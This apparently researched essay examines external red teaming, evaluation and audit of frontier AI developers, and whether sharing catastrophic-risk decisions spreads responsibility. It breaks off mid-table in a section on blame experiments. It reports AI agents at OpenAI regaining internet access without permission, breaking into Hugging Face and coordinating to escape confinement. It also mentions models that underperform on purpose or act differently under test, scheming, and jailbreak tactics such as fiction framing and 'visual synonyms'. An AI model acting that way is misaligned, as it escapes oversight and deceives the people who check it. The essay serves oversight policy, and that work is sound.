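# Sharing Responsibility for Catastrophic-Risk Decisions: External Red Teaming and Assurance of AI Developers

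## What do outside red teams and assessors do for AI developers?

In external assurance, an outside assessor tests an AI developer's models or examines its practices. The assessor can be any body that the developer neither owns nor runs. A developer here is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of the work concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or loss of human control over AI systems. Assessors try to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, whether it would work against the people supervising it, and whether the developer's precautions would hold if it did.

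Outside red teams and assessors now mostly advise AI developers. Some people want them to share responsibility for deciding whether a model that could cause a catastrophe is safe enough to train, use or release.

### The decisions at stake

A developer has to judge whether a risk is acceptable at several points in a model's life. It decides whether to start a training run and, because the model gains abilities during training, whether to continue it. It decides whether to allow internal deployment, which is use by its own staff, often well before the public has access. It also decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. If something goes wrong, it decides whether to pause training, use or release, and when to resume.

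Outside testing long focused on release, but Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the assessor Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." A 2026 incident at OpenAI supports his view. AI agents running inside the company regained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, taking more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, lists the decisions that employees made along the way, none of them about release: how to test an unreleased model whose abilities were unknown, whether to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating to escape confinement, and how soon to resume training after a partial fix.

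Developers make most of these decisions under a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The usual procedure has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several developers. Internal teams first test whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

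That last judgement belongs to senior management. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy had the final say. Outside assessors give these people evidence but have no vote. The Forum writes that their work can complement internal processes but does not replace them. When Anthropic took on a new assessor in September 2026, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility."

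### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and assurance

The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". It reached AI through cybersecurity, where a red team tries to break into a real system as a hacker would, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. People who work on AI use the term more loosely, and many apply it to any test of a model's abilities. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop broadly agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but also that the field had no best practices for it. In the strict sense, red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave dangerously in order to find its weaknesses. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

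A developer might train a new model, plan to sell it as a general assistant, and worry that it could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus.

An evaluation measures the ability itself. Testers give the model a fixed set of laboratory problems and compare its score with that of human virologists. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Testers can't measure what a model is able to do if it refuses to answer, so they often want a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a looser evaluation for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, in which biology experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish with a helpful-only model, then rated how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

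Red teamers more often attack the version that customers would get, with its safeguards switched on. They might present a dangerous request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces. If an attack works, the developer can reproduce the conversation and try to block it. For example, outside testers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for things that merely look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

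An audit examines the developer's claims and practices as well as the model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes an audit as a check against criteria fixed in advance, much as an accounting firm checks a financial statement against an accounting standard. If the developer in the example says that it followed its framework and that the model fell short of the threshold for virus-making, an auditor would ask for records that the public cannot see. The auditor would check whether the company tested the version it means to sell, and whether the laboratory questions cover the steps that experts regard as the bottleneck in making a weapon or only general microbiology. If a score fell just under the threshold, the auditor would also ask whether anyone ran the test again.

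Unlike accounting, AI has no settled standard to audit against. The closest equivalent in practice is a review of a risk report, in which a developer describes the risks of its models and explains why it judges them acceptable. Such a review can produce findings that a test of the model alone could not. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit assessor, published its review of part of an Anthropic report, which had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but left open whether the risk was actually low. On a later Anthropic report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's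 own early-warning threshold.

The purpose of all this work is assurance, which is justified confidence that a safety claim is true among people who cannot check it themselves. They cannot check because developers keep much of the evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Assessors examine the private material on the public's behalf and publish their reasoned conclusions. A health minister who reads that an assessor found the virus safeguards adequate gains assurance only if the assessor was competent, saw enough evidence, and could have published the opposite conclusion.

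### Why a failed attack proves little

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, according to CSET. One example is enough to show that a model will explain how to make a virus, but showing that it never will would require testing every possible conversation, which no team can do. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. If the tester had found nothing, Anthropic would have learned only that one skilled person could not get through in three weeks.

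Even when every attack a red team tries fails, the result can be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt independently had the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops below 5% only when *p* is greater than about 0.001. The result is therefore still compatible with a success rate of one in a thousand, and at that rate a million attempts by the public would produce about a thousand successes. The assumption of equal, independent attempts also favors the developer, because real attackers learn from their failures and tell one another what worked.

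Red teaming has other gaps that more attempts would not close. The developer may change the model or its safeguards after the test. The red team may lack the skills of the people it is imitating. CSET also points out that testers usually examine a model by itself, but the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, depends partly on the network under attack. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness. It may even underperform on purpose. OpenAI gave several assessors access to models' written reasoning partly to help them catch this.

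Evaluations have the same limitation, since a test may fail to draw out an ability the model has. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, considers the science too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Like CSET, it calls an evaluation's result a snapshot.

A developer that wants to claim safety therefore needs more than a list of failed attacks. One useful argument concerns the model's ability. If the helpful-only model cannot guide a novice through the laboratory work, it matters much less whether someone can trick the public version into trying. Another argument draws on evidence about the whole company, such as how it monitors its models and responds to warnings. METR (2026) told its supporters in a June progress report that a broad assessment of this kind had let it put a bound on risk without the caveats that earlier projects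 needed, and it credited the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. METR was describing its own work to its funders, but the explanation makes sense because an assessor who can see how a company handles its models has evidence beyond the absence of a successful attack.

### Who the assessors are

Specialised research organisations, most of them non-profits, do much of the best-known work. METR studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and whether people could lose control of them. According to METR, it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and paid-for usage. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce builds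 tools for analysing how AI agents behave, and in November 2026 it agreed to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). SecureBio covers biological risks.

Commercial firms have joined them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards.

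Governments also test models through their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. An early member of the US institute's staff told Lawfare that its mandate was to advance the science through guidelines, research and testing before deployment. Government testers have an advantage where the relevant knowledge is classified, since developers may lack both the data and the expertise. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits its work with the two institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems".

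The field is young. OpenAI has invited outside red teamers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. That summer, according to TIME, OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes left to found what became METR, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. In 2023 OpenAI began to support independent evaluations before release, starting with GPT-4. For some time afterwards, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In 2025 assessors also started to review developers' methods and written arguments, and in 2026 METR tried out assessments of whole companies instead of single models. That September, after the Hugging Face incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let assessors work inside their companies. By mid-November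 METR had started at Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced a first group of four assessors. Several researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's version was much narrower than its promise.

### Internal audit and outside assessment

Large companies, especially banks, already employ people to check their own risk management. Schuett recommends that AI developers adopt an arrangement in which the teams that build and sell the product manage its risks, while specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them. Internal auditors, who do neither job, examine whether the whole system works. They report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee, so that senior managers cannot simply suppress an unwelcome finding.

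An internal audit team differs from an internal red team, which attacks models rather than judging how the company is governed. Ahmad and colleagues note that internal red teamers are useful early on, when outsiders would not yet know where to look, and when legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away.

Internal auditors can keep monitoring a company after an outside assessor has left, and Schuett suggests that they could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. But he acknowledges that senior managers can capture internal auditors. Their assurance also goes to the board, which may not disclose a finding that the company tested a model badly. Schuett considers external auditors and public supervisors even more independent.

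How much more depends partly on where one draws the line between internal and external auditors. Schuett treats METR as external because it is not part of the companies whose models it tests, though METR prefers to be thought of as a research organisation. He notes, however, that METR would count as internal under the test used by Birhane and colleagues in a 2024 paper on AI auditing, which asks whether the auditor has a contract with the company. This matters because an assessor that needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model has to accept terms in return, and OpenAI's terms include reviewing and approving what the assessor publishes.

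## Why should developers not make these decisions alone?

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that decisions about training, deploying and using the most capable language models "should not be left solely in the hands of" the companies that build them. Several arguments support this position, and the kind of outsider needed depends on the argument. If developers lack specialist knowledge, they need experts such as virologists. If financial interests bias their judgement, they need people with no financial stake in the company. If the public deserves a say in these decisions, experts and disinterested auditors may not provide it.

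### What outsiders know

A general-purpose model can go wrong in almost any field, and no single team has the expertise to examine them all. Anderljung and colleagues give biosecurity as an example. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes knowledge of pathogens and of how governments stop such weapons from spreading, and perhaps only a few government bodies have that knowledge. They think even a developer that tried earnestly would be unlikely to find every important flaw. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. It expects Accenture to bring experience of how businesses use AI, and says evaluators working inside the company can identify blind spots.

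The argument rests on two questionable assumptions, that the missing knowledge exists outside the company and that outsiders can get close enough to the model to use it. Most safety expertise on the leading models sits inside the companies that build them, according to an article in Fortune (2026) that supports the proposed FRONTIER Act partly as a way to build up expertise elsewhere. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that someone at one developer said "External evaluators are very slow" and that the company was far better at drawing out a model's capabilities. The remark is a second-hand paraphrase and serves the company's interests, but it is plausible, because the people who trained a model know its quirks and can run it as often as they like. Axios reports that outsiders often share one access point with other testers and reach its usage cap before they can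 finish a large test.

So outsiders' advantage comes much more from their knowledge of subjects such as pathogens, power grids and classified weapons than from their knowledge of the model. The developer's engineers need a virologist to tell them whether the model's output is dangerous, and she needs their help to get the best out of the model. That is a good reason to work together, but working together doesn't give her a say in whether the model is released. The company could hire her, or read her report and release the model anyway.

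### Money and rivalry

A company may have reasons not to listen to warnings. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, raises a concern beyond money in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He doubts that people who have put great effort into building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, which would make a developer's own safety staff poor judges too.

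Anderljung and colleagues describe two ways bias could do harm. A company may know about a danger and hide it, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. Or it may put "blinders on" and avoid finding out, which is harder to catch because it leaves no incriminating document. A team that never ran a virology test can truthfully say it has no evidence of a problem. An assessor who only verifies the developer's claims would miss dangers the developer never tested for, so assessors also need the freedom to choose their own tests.

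Developers themselves acknowledge these incentives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls that race "very real" but believes that companies can also compete on safety, for instance because job candidates prefer a responsible employer.

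Outsiders may also be biased. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but would gain much less than a company's employees from going faster. This argument fits university scientists better than paid assessors. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that letting developers pick their assessors creates a further conflict of interest.

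Friendship can also compromise an assessor that refuses the companies' money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to decline to assess Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. Still, the case for involving outsiders only requires them to be less biased than the developer, and an assessor with friends at a company has a weaker reason to favour a release than an employee with shares in it.

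That advantage shrinks if the developer controls the assessment. Anderljung and colleagues therefore propose six requirements for outside scrutiny, whose initials spell ASPIRE.

| Requirement | What it demands | Precedent or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The underlying model, related models, background information and the ability to train the model further | Wider access makes it likelier that someone leaks or steals the model |
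| Searching attitude | Creative attempts to find unknown problems, beyond fixed tests | Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators tested them |
| Proportionality | More scrutiny for models that are more capable, more novel or more widely used | In aviation, a new design gets more scrutiny than a change to an old one |
| Independence | The developer gives up some control over who the assessors are, what they ask, what they see and whom they tell | Enron's auditors lacked independence from its management and missed its fraud |
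| Resources | Enough time, pay and computing power, with at least six months of scrutiny for the leading models of 2023 | Rushed certification was one cause of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
| Expertise | Specialists from many fields, including some whom only governments employ | The committee overseeing Enron's auditors lacked expertise and resources |

Without these conditions, they warn, scrutiny could create a false sense of security. Their remedy is milder than their opening claim suggests. They want outside findings to inform decisions about whether to start training, continue it, release a model or recall it, but they give nobody outside the company a vote and still regard the developer as mainly responsible for safety.

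### Evidence that cannot be published

Anthropic gives a more practical reason, which is that assessors can examine evidence it cannot publish. It says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret, so publishing it would not be enough. It also endorses public scepticism about companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

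This reason depends on what the assessor can disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers still have to take someone's word for the result, so they gain only if METR's word is more trustworthy than Anthropic's. The case for having outsiders examine secrets on the public's behalf therefore rests on the claim that they are less biased than the developer.

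Cotra would rather have assessors publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then check their judgement, and a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. She also thinks it is too early to talk of verification, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She therefore wants outsiders to generate new evidence, as scientists do.

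### People who bear the risk

Even a perfectly informed and disinterested developer would be deciding for other people. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can refuse to use it, but can't opt out of a pandemic it helped to start. Amodei writes in the first of his essays that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* proposes an independent public-interest layer between corporate self-regulation and the state. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deborah Raji says she values outside audits because they provide evidence "focused on the concerns of an affected population".

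Saunders developed this argument furthest. He imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and wrote eight principles that might have kept him from doing harm. The first is to seek as broad and legitimate an authority for a decision as circumstances allow. The project's leaders hid it from most of Congress. Saunders thinks legislators should know about such a project, and that other countries and the public should ideally be involved when a risk faces the whole world. He accepts that time and secrecy limit how widely a decision can be shared, but thinks secrecy should be justified by a specific threat rather than a general fear of enemies. At a minimum, he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part.

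His second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and requires independent parties to review the case. He ranks a safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing, near the top of the possible evidence. Extensive tests that fail to reveal dangerous capabilities rank lower. An argument that no outsider has examined ranks near the bottom, and "Vibes" ranks last.

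By Saunders's account, OpenAI fell short of these principles. An early draft of its safety framework did not specify whether the company would release a model it rated "Critical", a level that included models able to help create a pathogen capable of killing millions. A senior executive asked whether OpenAI might want to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing High or Critical models unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The framework also left unclear what role, if any, outsiders would have.

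OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements that threatened them with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. Saunders noticed that the company could have fired a dissenting member of the advisory group and then used such an agreement to keep that person from telling the public or the government. OpenAI took steps to undo these arrangements after they became public.

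He also criticises Anthropic. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have created a state body called the Frontier Model Division to advise the attorney general. Saunders hoped it would recruit people who understood AI and could represent the public in risky decisions. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the division from the bill, saying that its mandate was vague and that it might impede innovation.

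Readers who replied to Saunders mostly shared his aims, but some doubted that broader authority is better. One argued that a very large audience can hold people only to the crude principles all its members share. An organisation that tries to answer to "the public" finds that people misunderstand it, explains itself less, and ends up speaking only through its press office. A very small or like-minded audience also fails, because it doesn't notice inconsistencies. This reader preferred a small, trusted group, such as auditors or a non-profit board, that watches closely and works in view of a wider public. Another would have focused on informing the public rather than giving it authority. Saunders conceded that he had perhaps been too idealistic, but still wanted companies to try to involve more people.

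Saunders also softened his second principle. He had suggested that benefits might need to outweigh downsides ten to one, but a reader objected that this margin would stop almost any honest developer. He then proposed something more like a 95% chance of doing net good, after allowing for one's own bias.

The objection to a broad audience supports using outside assessors, who can check a developer on the public's behalf. But nobody elected them, so their checks don't give the public a say. In *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, technical experts diagnose the problem and officials decide which trade-offs society should accept. A virologist can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but she has no special standing to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth an earlier cancer drug.

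### An outside "no"

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposed a system that divides these roles. A national regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would set triggers, such as a dangerous ability or a certain amount of computing power used in training. If a model met a trigger, its developer would have obligations. One would be to hold back release until outside organisations had spent a minimum sum, over a minimum number of months, searching for hazards of a kind specified in advance. If they found one, the developer would have to try to fix it and then repeat the process until a search found nothing. Hazards could include giving customers capabilities they had no licence for, helping with crimes, or pursuing goals of the model's own. If the hazards were clearly specified, the regulator could pay bounties for finding them.

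In a follow-up, Clymer compared the process to a trial. The FDA sometimes holds hearings where a drug's manufacturer and outside experts argue before officials about whether the drug is safe. In Clymer's version, the developer defends the model and the red team prosecutes it. The red team could sometimes make its case without catching the model misbehaving. It might show that weaker models deceive people after the same kind of training, and argue that the stronger one looks safe only because it can avoid getting caught.

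If the rounds are repeated until one finds nothing, a dangerous model can eventually pass by chance. Suppose that such a model has an 80% chance of failing any one round and that the developer's patches never reach the underlying fault. The model has a 20% chance of passing the first round, but about a 49% chance of passing at least one of the first three (1 − 0.8³). Saunders calls it "unacceptably perilous" to rely on such patches where the risk is catastrophic, because a developer that doesn't understand a fault can't know how many similar ones remain. It would help to impose another obligation on Clymer's list, which requires the developer to present an argument that the model is safe and the regulator to find that argument sufficient.

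A developer might even welcome an outside refusal. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a 2026 letter in which employees of the leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In an invented example, two developers each have a risky model, and each values the safety gained from delaying either model at 4. Delaying alone costs a company 10 in lost business, so it ends up 6 worse off. If both delay, each gains 8 in safety and loses only 1 in business, so each ends up 7 better off. But if they agreed to delay, either could secretly break the agreement and take the other's customers, so each would want proof that its rival was complying. Amodei proposes that this proof come from embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He argues that coordination would let companies slow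 down without sacrificing commercial advantage.

The letter and Amodei's plan support a refusal that binds the whole industry. Neither shows that an assessor's refusal would help one company stop alone. That company would still lose the 10, and its investors could ask why it had chosen such a strict assessor. A developer that invites an assessor in can also withdraw the invitation, and Gyges makes this point about METR's authority at Anthropic. Whether assessors should have the power to block a release is a separate question.

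Developers do sometimes slow down despite the pressure to continue. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported by September 2026 that they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. But they did so after a series of incidents. A refusal from outside the company would matter most before any incident, when the only warning is a test result.

### Spreading the blame

A company that decides alone to release a model may have a strong reason to deny the model's faults, because it would take all the blame for them. It would have less to lose by being honest if an assessor or a regulator had shared the decision. Explicit statements of this argument are hard to find, and people who favour outside assessment usually hope that it will expose developers to more blame. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". Clymer suggested bounties for whistleblowers,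 and fines for developers that skip the required checks on a model that later turns out to be dangerous. Both measures would discourage developers from hiding problems by making it riskier to do so, rather than by reducing the blame they face for admitting them.

The nearest published argument concerns duties rather than blame. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a "responsibility gap" in which people think of AI developers as solely responsible for safety, although public bodies and the companies that build applications on the models share the duty. Application builders trust that the underlying model is safe enough, public bodies have rarely thought of testing it themselves, and most people able to run expert tests at scale work for the developers.

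Kennedy and colleagues propose to fill the gap with red-teaming exercises involving public bodies and ordinary people, and they describe three from 2024. In one, open to any adult living in the United States, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. The 30 highest scorers formed the red team for a second exercise, on office software. In a third, with Singapore's government, testers looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. These exercises show that public bodies can organise large-scale testing, but they provide little evidence about testing for catastrophic risks, where useful testers need rare expertise and a successful attack may produce information that nobody should spread.

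The blame argument also has a weakness, even if sharing a decision can divide the blame for it. A company that expects to carry only a third of the blame for a disaster has less reason to hide a fault, but also less reason to look for it and fix it. And honesty matters most before release, when admitting a fault would mainly delay the product and reduce sales. Tobacco companies would have had sales to protect no matter how many outsiders had approved their products. Saunders's example of the dismissed adviser suggests a simpler remedy, letting an outsider see the problem before the company has decided what to say about it.

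## Does sharing a decision reduce anyone's responsibility for it?

The word "responsibility" covers at least five things: a person may have the task of doing something, have caused an outcome, deserve blame for it, owe others an explanation, or have to pay for the harm. The idea that an assessor could take some of the blame off a developer treats responsibility as one thing that people can divide.

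Suppose a developer asks an assessor to test whether a model could help an amateur make a virus. The report is favourable, the developer releases the model, and someone makes a virus with it.

| Kind of responsibility | Can the developer pass it on? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Having the task | It can hand over the work, but still has to pick someone competent and read the report | The assessor runs the virology tests |
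| Causing the outcome | No, although other people can become causes too | The developer released the model, and the report may have helped to bring that about |
| Deserving blame | Not by agreement, because it depends on what each party did and could have known | A careless test is the assessor's fault, but doesn't excuse a developer who saw that it was careless |
| Owing an explanation | No, the duty can only be duplicated | The assessor explains its tests, and the developer explains why it released the model |
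| Paying for harm | Yes, people can divide a bill or insure against it | An insurer or the assessor might pay part, depending on the law |

Handing over a task affects whose omissions count. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss a puzzle called the Queen of England problem. Someone promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, and the plant dies. If that omission killed the plant, then the Queen's omission seems to have killed it too, since she didn't water it either. The obvious difference is that she had never promised to. Similarly, thousands of virologists failed to test the developer's model, but only the assessor had agreed to do it, so hiring the assessor adds someone whose failure to test it would matter.

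Whether the assessor also helped to cause the release depends on how the company used its report. Braham and van Hees count an action as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. If the company releases only models that pass, both the assessor's pass and the company's decision are causes. If the company would have released the model anyway, the pass is not a cause. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. The public might still believe that an assessor with no influence on the release had approved the model.

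### When nobody seems answerable

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any official morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, and argued for looking at what each person caused and chose.

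Assigning responsibility can be difficult even with only three parties. Imagine that an assessor finds that a model falls just short of being able to guide a novice through making a virus. The assessor tested the model without other software and says so in its report. The developer's safety framework requires only light safeguards for a model below the threshold, so the safety team adds only those. The board confirms that everyone followed the framework and approves the release. A customer then connects the model to a program for designing proteins, and the combination is good enough to make a virus. The assessor can point to the limits stated in its report, the safety team to the assessor's finding, and the board to two competent groups that followed the rules.

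Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome a "responsibility void" if several people's actions produced it but none of them is responsible for it. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could act autonomously, their conduct contributed to it, and they had a reasonable alternative that would have made such a contribution less likely. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each guesses between two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have picked a place with better odds, so neither is responsible for the failed meeting.

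In the virus case, all three parties acted freely and contributed, so their responsibility depends on whether they had reason to act differently. They might have had no such reason if each justifiably believed there was no chance that other software would make up for the model's weakness. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. They think it rarely happens in committees, because everyone has to be wrong, justified and certain at once, though they are less confident about other settings. Here certainty would be hard to justify, since customers routinely connect models to other software. Thompson (2014) similarly argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that failing to foresee a subordinate's particular mistake does not always excuse an executive, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

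So all three are probably to blame, but for different things. The assessor left out an obvious use of the model, the safety team relied on a narrow finding, and the board didn't ask what the tests had omitted. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They prove that in any decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes, some combination of choices and beliefs leads to either a void or fragmentation, unless one person can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. The theorem doesn't show that this happens often, and it treats every feature of an outcome as morally relevant, including trivial ones. But it would cover a joint decision between releasing a model, releasing it to a few customers and holding it back.

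This is an argument for leaving the decision with the developer. A chief executive with the final say is close to a dictator in this sense, and everybody knows whom to blame. Braham and van Hees still reject dictatorship, because it concentrates power and loses what other people know. They prefer fragmentation to voids, though they admit that fragmentation lets people argue endlessly about whose part was worse.

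Another kind of void is harder to dismiss when one of the parties is an assessor. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, recounts a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm considers cutting pay to fund safety measures. The members vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each member answers "no" to a different question, so all three oppose the cut. But each question gets two "yes" votes, so the committee approves it. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have blocked the cut by voting untruthfully.

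If a developer asks only whether a model crosses the virus threshold, and it doesn't, an honest assessor has to answer "no" even if it thinks the safeguards are poor and the release is a mistake. The assessor can't give a false answer to stop the release, because its value depends on reporting truthfully. It could avoid the problem by also giving its opinion of the release, if its contract allows. A developer that limits an assessor to narrow questions makes it more likely that everyone will answer honestly and the decision will still be one that nobody would defend.

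Thompson's remedy is to create more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". After a disaster, he wants investigators to find out who did what and then make particular people responsible for correcting faults in the organisation's design. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals, partly because this left reformers unsure which jobs to redesign. In the virus example, the framework could require one named person, possibly an outside assessor, to decide whether the tests matched how customers would use the model. Adding an assessor without such a defined job would only give the others one more person to blame.

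### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Braham and van Hees's conditions for responsibility apply to each person separately, which implies that there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. If two nurses are each supposed to check a dose and both skip the check, neither can claim to be only half at fault. Likewise, an assessor can become responsible for a decision without taking a third of the blame, or any of it, away from the developer.

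The amount of blame also doesn't have to match the amount of harm. Thompson observes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of the individuals' faults. A pandemic that killed millions might begin with one person leaving out a test and another failing to ask a question. Dividing the blame more carefully wouldn't make those faults large enough to match the harm.

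A developer deserves less blame for wrongly believing its model was safe if a competent, independent assessor searched hard and found nothing, just as a patient deserves less blame for a mistake made on a good doctor's advice. The developer is less to blame because it had better evidence, not because it shared the decision. A developer that picked a lenient assessor, or took less care because someone else was checking, has no such excuse.

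### Experiments on passing a decision to someone else

The public may not assign blame the way these philosophers would. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with students in Zurich. Each group of four had a player A, a player B and two recipients. A could choose between two ways of splitting points or make B choose. One split gave all four 5 points each, and the other gave A and B 9 each and the recipients 1 each. A point was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time. In the main version, one randomly selected recipient could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 from the other players. Recipients decided in advance how they would punish each possible sequence of choices.

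When the split was unfair, they mostly punished whoever had chosen it. The table also includes a version in which A could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of an unfair result.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

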